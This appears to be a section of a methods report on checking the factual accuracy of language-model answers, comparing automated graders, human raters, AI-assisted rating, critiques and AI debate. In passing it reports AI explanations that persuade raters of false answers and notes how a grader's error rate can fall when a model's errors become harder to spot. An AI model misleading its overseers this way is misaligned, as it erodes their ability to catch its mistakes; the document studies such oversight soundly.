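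The word "crowdsourced" is also slightly misleading, since Min and colleagues hired screened freelancers. But these freelancers worked fast, and most answers had only one rater, so SAFE did better than a single quick label. The study did not compare SAFE with a majority vote or with a specialist who had plenty of time.

By 2026, SAFE had become mainly a baseline for newer checkers, as in *ElementCheck* (2026). On the research reports that Huang and colleagues used, SAFE labelled 55.9% of claims correctly. About 40% of those claims were unsupported, so labelling every claim as supported would have been slightly more accurate, at about 60%.

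Several successors correct particular faults in SAFE's design. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) cites earlier work that found it better than previous checkers. FastFact, which *ElementCheck* describes, reads longer passages from each web page because the short extracts in search results often omit the evidence. FIRE searches only when its language model has low confidence in its answer. *MAD-Fact* reports that this saves money without reducing accuracy, but it also makes FIRE least likely to look up false claims that its model rates as true with high confidence.

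SAFE also relies on looking up each fact, which is often impossible for professional questions. To use SAFE on medical and legal cases, *Confirmation bias* (2025) had to add a step in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each case into a few smaller questions that a search engine could answer. Claude then combined SAFE's results into an overall verdict.

### Graders in OpenAI's system cards

AI companies use similar checkers to report how often their products are wrong. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims it marked false was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for the earlier model o3, and 26% lower for the faster version than for GPT-4o.

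To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

The section leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result, including the number of claims and raters, the raters' qualifications, the time they had and the sources they used. It also omits how many disagreements were decided each way and whether the inspectors knew which label came from the grader. Because people saw only claims that the grader had extracted, the test could not reveal errors in claims the grader had skipped.

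The agreement figure alone is a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose the grader flags 25 of 100 claims as false and people flag ten, including five that the grader also flagged. They agree on 75 claims, but the error rate is 25% according to the grader and 10% according to the people.

In the same card, OpenAI published more useful figures for its monitor of deceptive behaviour. It estimated that 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive, and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The same two figures for the factuality grader would show how often its flags are wrong and how often it misses errors.

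OpenAI used a different method to grade answers to two public sets of questions. The model o3 listed the claims in each answer, and other copies of o3 used a browsing tool to label the claims true, false or unsure, in batches of ten. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Language models sometimes favour text like their own, but that bias would have helped o3 here, so it can't explain GPT-5's lead. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't report how often humans agreed with this second grader.

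In 2026 OpenAI tested its models on harder prompts but published less about the grader. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), use a grader with web access on three sets of prompts. One set resembles fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another comes from conversations in which users reported an error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged. The table compares the four cards' sections on hallucinations.

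| Model | Card published | Prompts from ChatGPT users or on high-stakes subjects | Human agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Typical conversations | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | User-flagged | Not given |

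OpenAI may have checked the later graders without publishing the results. The 75% figure from 2025 can't replace such a check because it came from ordinary conversations, and a grader that is accurate on those may do worse on medicine or law.

A grader also needs a new check when the model it grades changes. Suppose an old model's claims are 10% false, and the grader catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

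measured error rate of the old model = 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

A new model is wrong just as often, but its errors are harder to notice, and the grader catches only 40% of them:

measured error rate of the new model = 0.4 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 8.5%

The measured rate has fallen by about a third, although the new model is no more accurate. The measured rate can also understate an improvement. If the grader had stayed equally good at catching errors and the true rate had fallen from 10% to 4%, the measured rate would have fallen only from 12.5% to 8%, a drop of 36% rather than 60%. OpenAI reports roughly 60% fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets, but a reader can't tell from that figure whether the real improvement was larger or smaller.

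One measure in the card for Astra relies partly on people. Besides counting all errors, OpenAI measured how often Astra repeated the specific error a user had reported. Users had already noticed these errors in real conversations, so the grader did not have to find them. But users can be mistaken too, and they report only the errors they notice.

### A test with planted errors

OpenAI and the SAFE team relied on their own judgement to settle disagreements. Findeis and colleagues avoided this by planting errors in one of two long answers, so they knew in advance which answer should win. They then gave the pairs to people and to several automatic judges, with and without a fact-checking tool based on SAFE.

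| Judge | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked simply for the better text | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with the longer ArenaHard instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Three non-expert raters, ties excluded | 76.8% | – |

The tool helped the simple judge a great deal, but better instructions helped almost as much. The ArenaHard instructions have the model write its own answer first, then compare it with the two it is judging. With these instructions, adding web search raised accuracy by only two points. Findeis and colleagues therefore advise developers to try simpler changes before building a complicated checker.

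The raters did slightly worse than the best automatic judges. This comparison leaves out the raters' ties, which made up about 18% of their judgements. That probably favours the raters, because people tend to declare a tie when they can't find a difference. If each tie counts as half right, their accuracy falls to about 72%. The researchers suggest that time limits and fatigue may have made the raters less accurate, but they did not test either explanation.

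Even here the gold labels are imperfect. GPT-4o-mini wrote both answers, so the one without planted errors may still contain false statements. A judge that noticed several of these could reasonably prefer the other answer and be marked wrong. The test also measures only whether a judge picks the better answer, which it can do after finding one planted error and missing the rest.

Automatic judges can also fail for reasons that have little to do with missing evidence. Findeis and colleagues gave them pairs of programs, each with a correct one from an existing collection and a faulty one from GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, possibly because models favour text written in a familiar style. When the judges could run the code, the ArenaHard version improved from 38% to 72%. External checks therefore helped more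 with programs than they had with facts, probably because running a program gives a clearer answer than reading search results.

The researchers recommend using automatic judges to complement people, partly because a model tuned to please such a judge might learn its mistakes.

### Checking citations at TREC

A comparison between human raters and an automated fact-checker is fairer when both read the same evidence, as they did at TREC 2024. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology organised by the US standards institute NIST. That year, teams submitted systems that answer questions from a large collection of web pages and cite a passage for each sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared how NIST's trained raters and GPT-4o judged those citations.

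The human raters and GPT-4o each had to decide whether a passage fully supported a sentence, partly supported it or did not support it. Neither had to search for evidence or decide whether the passage was true. To save money, they judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. The human raters labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch and another 4,165 after seeing GPT-4o's label.

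| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 14 |
| Raw agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" labels from raters | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" labels from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

When the raters labeled from scratch, their agreement with GPT-4o was modest, even though the task required no searching. The raters found no support much more often than GPT-4o did, while GPT-4o found partial support more often. They still ranked the competing systems similarly, with rank correlations all above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. An automated checker can therefore be good enough to choose between systems even when many of its individual labels are in doubt.

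Agreement may have risen to 72% because GPT-4o's label drew raters' attention to evidence they would have overlooked, or because raters accepted the label to save effort. The two groups of questions also differed, which may explain some of the rise. Cases that GPT-4o labeled fully supported and the rater labeled unsupported were about equally common in both conditions (5.9% and 6.3%). The extra agreement came mostly from cases involving partial support, where it is easiest for raters to defer to GPT-4o.

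Thakur and colleagues then drew 15 disagreements per question, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. When the first rater had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the first rater 31% of the time and with neither 18% of the time. When the first rater had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures for GPT-4o and the first rater were 52% and 37%. The researchers conclude that a language model may be a reliable alternative to human raters for this task.

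The evidence for SAFE looks stronger than the evidence for GPT-4o, but the GPT-4o evidence comes from a better procedure because the extra judge was independent. If this judge's labels are correct, GPT-4o was more accurate than the first raters by about nine percentage points (44% × (51% − 31%)). But one person's labels are an unreliable standard. The judge labeled half of the disputed pairs as full support, while GPT-4o mostly labeled them as partial support and the first raters most often chose no support, so the three applied noticeably different definitions of the labels.

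Llama 3.1 labelled the same pairs but was a poor check on GPT-4o. It agreed with GPT-4o far more than the independent person did, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.29 in the pairs rated from scratch. Both models seldom answered "no support", so their agreement may show only that language models tend to use the scale in the same way.

People and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. Raters sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence about Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas both being 19, although the passage gave both ages. Others seem to have relied on memory. One found full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles in a passage that did not mention him. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or gave "partial support" to a passage that only shared the sentence's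 subject. Because their mistakes differ, people and GPT-4o can each catch some of the other's.

### The circular argument

OpenAI and the SAFE team cited agreement with human labels as evidence that the checker works, then cited the disagreements as evidence that the people were wrong. But if human labels are too unreliable to count against the checker, agreement with them is also weaker evidence in its favour.

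A simple formula shows what is missing. When every claim is either true or false:

raters' error rate + checker's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × share of claims both get wrong

OpenAI's grader and the human raters disagreed on 25% of claims. Suppose an impartial judge found the grader right in four fifths of those disagreements. The grader would then be wrong on 5% of all claims and the raters on 20%, plus any claims that both got wrong. Inspecting the disagreements can't reveal these shared errors. If they made up another 10% of claims, the grader's accuracy would be 85% rather than 95%.

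Comparing human raters with an automated fact-checker can still show which is better, because shared errors count equally against both. The circular argument is therefore a smaller problem for the claim that the checker outperforms the raters than for the claim that it is accurate. The comparison still needs an impartial judge, and researchers have tried several ways of finding one.

When researchers plant errors, they know the correct labels in advance and don't need the raters or the checker to supply them. Huang and colleagues could therefore show that their audits made specialists' labels more accurate, at least on items with planted errors, without assuming that each revision was an improvement.

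Huang and colleagues recorded the reasons for each accepted change, and Niwa and colleagues recorded the web address and passage behind each label. Someone who distrusts the result can read the passage instead of choosing between two unexplained verdicts. This works less well when neither side found the decisive page.

In *Inside-Out* (2025), researchers checked separate samples of the answers a language-model judge had accepted and rejected, then scaled the results up to the full groups. In one category, they estimated that about 130 of 2,887 accepted answers were wrong. They also checked 135 of the 311,324 rejected answers and found no mistakes. But that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.2%, or nearly 7,000 wrongly rejected answers, which is more than twice the number the judge had accepted. A large group therefore needs a large sample even when errors are rare.

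*MUCH* used both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to label claims, discarded every answer containing a claim on which they disagreed, and compared the remaining labels with those of two people on 865 claims from 200 answers. Discarding the disputed answers removes many doubtful labels, but it probably also leaves a set that is easier than the original. Both models also come from OpenAI and may share mistakes.

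### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A developer can still use a checker that makes mistakes, provided people measure how large those mistakes are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published a method for this, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings judged by language models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites it.

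The checker labels every claim, and people label a random sample of the same claims. The difference between the two in the sample is an estimate of the checker's bias, which the developer adds to the checker's overall result:

corrected error rate = checker's error rate on all claims + (errors it missed − false alarms) / claims people checked

Suppose a checker flags 6% of 10,000 claims as false. People check 200 claims chosen at random, and the checker has flagged 12 of these, also 6%. The labels compare as follows:

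| | People: false | People: true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: false | 10 | 2 |
| Checker: true | 8 | 180 |

People found eight errors that the checker had missed and two false alarms:

corrected error rate = 6% + (8 − 2) / 200 = 9%

The people alone would have given the same estimate, because they marked 18 of the 200 claims as false. The checker's contribution is to make the estimate more precise. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true value by chance, has two parts. One comes from the correction, in which each missed error counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and every other claim as 0. The other comes from the checker's own rate:

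variance of the correction = (10/200 − 0.03²) / 200 ≈ 0.000246

variance of the checker's rate = 0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000 ≈ 0.000006

standard error = √(0.000246 + 0.000006) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

For the human labels alone it is larger:

standard error = √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 6% to 12% with the checker and from 5% to 13% without it. People working alone would have to check about 326 claims to match the narrower interval, so the checker saves 126 human labels, which would cost about $945 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid.

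The checker's uncorrected estimate of 6% would have been three points too low, even though its standard error of only 0.24 points would have made it look by far the most precise of the three.

The method saves money only if the checker usually agrees with the people. In the example, they disagree on 5% of claims. If they disagreed on 25%, as in OpenAI's test, and people still marked 9% as false, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. The developer would do better to use the 200 human labels alone.

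An extension called PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proposed in 2023, deals with this by giving the checker a weight:

corrected error rate = people's rate in the sample + weight × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the checker. The data determine the best weight, which is close to 0 when the checker's labels are only weakly related to people's. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error only slightly, to 1.5 points.

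Both versions need a random sample. If people check only the claims on which the automated checker had low confidence, as some projects do to save effort, the simple formula no longer applies. The real standard error is also larger than calculated here when many sampled claims come from the same few answers.

### When the human labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, so it estimates the share of claims that these people would have marked as false if they had checked all 10,000. With 200 labeled claims, each wrong label moves the estimate by half a percentage point. If the people and the checker had both missed four more false claims in the sample, the true correction would have been (12 − 2) / 200, or 5%, and the error rate would have been 11% instead of 9%.

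The standard error doesn't account for the raters' mistakes, because it measures only the random variation from sampling claims. Suppose the raters miss 30% of false claims, a realistic level judging by Huang and colleagues' unaided specialists, and never reject a true one. A measured error rate of 9% then implies a true rate of 9% / 0.7, or about 12.9%, which lies outside the 95% interval. Paying the same people to check 2,000 claims would narrow the interval around 9% and make the wrong estimate look more certain.

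Known-answer items can supply a second correction. If they show how often raters catch false claims and how often they reject true ones, the developer can calculate:

true error rate = (corrected error rate − share of true claims rejected) / (share of false claims caught − share of true claims rejected)

If raters catch 70% of false claims and reject no true ones, a measured rate of 9% false claims corrects to 12.9%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the known-answer items used to estimate the raters' error rates. Because the number of these items is limited, the corrected rate is less certain than the original estimate.

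A developer might instead ask an expert to review the human labels in the sample. The expert needs to check the ten disagreements and also some of the 180 claims that both sides called true, without being told that both sides accepted those claims.

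## Trials of selecting, training and assisting raters

Developers who automate most of the checking still need some accurate human labels to correct the machine. Researchers have tried to get accurate labels by testing raters before hiring them, giving them practice or bonuses, and showing them what a machine has found.

### Testing raters before hiring them

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably rate summaries. Only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99% could apply. The 200 applicants studied examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. One question was whether everything in the summary was also in the article.

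Despite the entry requirements, 62 applicants failed an attention check, and only 26 answered well enough to continue. In the second stage, the researchers accepted everyone who finished about an hour of rating, which came to 12 people, or 6% of the applicants. One of the 12 had submitted most of the tasks in less time than it takes to read the articles.

Eight of the twelve then completed a longer job, scoring how much of one summary's information also appeared in another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had met the same entry requirements but had not taken a test.

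This higher agreement did not clearly bring higher accuracy. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected raters' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65), which is too imprecise to establish whether the raters were accurate. Three GPT models reached correlations of 0.73 to 0.83 with the experts, which suggests that the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct ratings. They had compared applicants' answers with their own on only three summaries, and the second stage mainly tested stamina. Projects that need accurate factuality labels would do better to test applicants on many items with known answers.

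### Dividing the work by machine confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested having people rate only the sentences that an automated checker was likely to misjudge, rather than every sentence. The 1,918 sentences in the study came from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters from Prolific, who could search the web, decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, and scored raters who couldn't decide as wrong.

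The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on examples written by human raters. Like SAFE, it splits text into claims and checks them with web searches. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 runs. They took the most common verdict, and the checker's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave it. If 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate and 13 call it inaccurate, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

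Overall, the checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for their majority vote. An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, and the researchers don't explain the difference. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the order was reversed: the checker was right on 60.5% and the raters' vote on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the vote for those 280 sentences and the checker for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%:

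gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy − checker's accuracy) = 280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 more correct labels. The gain is limited because people never see the sentences on which the checker is confidently wrong, which account for about 125 of the roughly 205 remaining errors. The 89.3% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the checker alone.

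### What to show the rater

The checker might also help people with the difficult sentences, even though it is less accurate than people on those sentences. To find out which parts of its output are useful, Jain and colleagues divided Prolific raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. The other nine saw different combinations of the checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, or a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All the assisted raters read warnings that the information could be misleading.

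The table shows single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of the groups. The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
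| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the verdict and the reasoning behind it did very well when the checker was right and very badly when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people accept a machine's wrong suggestion and do worse than they would have without it. Telling raters that the checker had low confidence did not prevent this. Raters who saw the verdict and the confidence but not the reasoning also over-relied on the checker. Among raters who saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

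Quotations helped raters when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a rater can read a quotation without adopting the checker's conclusion. The full list of search results did not help by itself and took raters the longest to work through, so the benefit apparently came from selecting the quotations.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the table suggests. Their six-point advantage has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group. If none of the displays had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

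Paying for accuracy made little difference. The researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. The accuracy of unaided raters rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raters who saw the verdict and reasoning still over-relied on them.

### What changed with practice

The ten groups had produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore showed search results and quotations to 264 more raters. Single raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority votes with the checker's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

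This was the study's best result, but the quotations may not account for all of the gain over the unaided raters' 89.3%. Anyone who had taken part before could take part again, so many of these raters probably had experience. In a third wave, also open to experienced raters, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%, which suggests how much experience matters. On the difficult sentences they reached 74.1%, and quotations no longer gave a significant improvement. The fullest display, which included reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

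The table shows the accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when a majority vote decided the difficult ones.

| Who decided the difficult sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 87.7% |
| First wave, unaided | 89.3% |
| Extra raters with search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Third wave, unaided | 90.3% |
| Third wave with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Third wave with the fullest display | 88.9% |

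Within the third wave, quotations added only 0.2 points, so much of the two-point gain that seemed to come from them may have come from experience. The third wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, fewer than the extra raters supplied, which may be why its votes did not reach 91.3%.

It is also uncertain whether practice made the raters better. The researchers didn't assign people at random to practise, and those who rate well may be more likely to come back. Raters in the third wave also worked more slowly, at 13 sentences an hour across its four conditions compared with 25 in the first wave, partly because of the time spent reading the checker's output.

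All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with other people's labels. Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority vote became the gold label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate. Mistakes are probably most common on the sentences that were also difficult for the checker. If 10% of the gold labels for the 280 sentences were wrong, that would be 28 labels, nearly as many as the 30 that unaided raters had gained.

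People with relevant experience may be better at rejecting bad advice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored educational videos, then revised their scores after seeing an AI's scores and comments. The researchers had planted 26 wrong scores among the AI's. Across pairs of one planted and one sound score, the experts agreed less with the planted score about 77% of the time. Their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. But reconsidering their scores may have helped by itself, and the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments.

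### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found even stronger over-reliance on ChatGPT. They divided 80 Prolific workers into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements people had written about Wikipedia articles to fool other people. ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages with each claim and explained whether the claim was true. It was right 78% of the time.

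In the table, the approximate figures for all claims follow from the next two columns and ChatGPT's accuracy.

| What raters saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
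| Explanations for and against | About 69% | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, explanations were as useful as passages and took less than half the time to read. But when an explanation was wrong, raters did worse than chance. Many said the wrong explanations looked convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were mistaken.

Raters who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim stated, in roundabout language, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then gave places of death and burial that confirmed the claim. Raters have much less to notice when a wrong explanation is consistent with itself.

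Raters took slightly longer with both the passages and the explanation than with the passages alone, and they were not significantly more accurate. Showing them arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but they lost much of the benefit of a correct explanation because ChatGPT could also write a persuasive case for the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball for wins as a manager, its supporting argument simply repeated the wrong rank, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth.

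Passages improved accuracy by 14 points here, more than twice the six points that quotations added in Jain and colleagues' ten-group experiment. The results probably differ largely because Si and colleagues' unaided raters saw only the claim and were mostly guessing, whereas the unaided Google DeepMind raters could do their own research. A developer whose raters already search the web should therefore expect the smaller gain, or none if the raters are experienced.

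### Critiques that point out errors

A machine can point out specific problems for the rater to check instead of giving a verdict. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for computer code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code without knowing where the bugs were. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, although they took a median of about 50 minutes for each review.

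Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often. On naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and rated it much lower in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly low only 6% of the time.

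The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates the effect of critiques on raters, because the higher figure covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised. These answers also had no gold labels, so some contractors may have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented. This risk is greater with factual answers than with code, which contractors can run to check.

### Debates between two machines

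In an AI debate, two language models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time.

Debates between persuasive debaters do not necessarily favour falsehood. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that language models acting as judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

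*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 judges, chosen from 650 candidates on Prolific, half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but for sceptical judges the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

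Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, drew their cases from little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each of the 507 participants across five experiments judged one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

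These judges' accuracy started low because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a wrong belief about the topic. The experiment shows that debate can correct misconceptions, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two answers and is far too low for gold labels.

Debate did not help the Google DeepMind raters. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained their checker to argue both sides, and that raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. The choice of sentences probably mattered too, because raters saw the debates on sentences where the checker was less accurate than they were, so they had less to learn from its arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

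The usual comparison also favours debate, because few developers would use an adviser that is wrong half of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If p is the share of claims on which the adviser is right, and judges respond in the same way:

accuracy with one adviser = p × 84% + (1 − p) × 37%

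This exceeds the 70.1% for debate once the adviser is right on more than about 70% of claims. In Si and colleagues' results, the same calculation puts the threshold for a single explanation to work better than arguments on both sides at 60%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time in that study, so single explanations worked better overall even though they badly misled raters when they were wrong.

A high average can therefore hide the damage a single adviser does. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it. These cases matter most to a developer who wants human raters to catch a machine's mistakes.

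### The cost in rater time

The table gives the time for each remedy, partly calculated from published rates of pay and work.

| Remedy | Study | Rater time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing applicants | Zhang and colleagues | About half an hour per applicant, or nine to ten hours per accepted rater |
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | About 4 minutes per rating |
| Wikipedia passages | Si and colleagues | 2.5 minutes per claim |
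| Machine's explanation | Si and colleagues | 1 minute per claim |
| Editing a machine's critique | McAleese and colleagues | Unknown; about 50 minutes for a review without help |
| Debate or single adviser | Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes per claim |

The selection procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each accepted rater. That is a small expense if each rater goes on to rate thousands of claims, but a lot for a small project. The cost was this low partly because applicants earned only about $2 an hour for the first test.

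Dividing the work between people and a machine according to the machine's confidence saves far more time than any way of displaying evidence. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence, people needed roughly 420 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences in the first wave. Using quotations to rate only the 280 difficult sentences would take about 105 hours, and the combined labels would be more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists saved time in a similar way by auditing only a machine's disputed verdicts.

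Those 105 hours would produce about 67 more correct labels than the checker alone, so each extra correct label takes about an hour and a half of rater time. Debate would have to be much more accurate to be worth using, because in the 11 minutes that one person spends on a debate, a project could collect nearly three ratings with quotations and take a majority vote.
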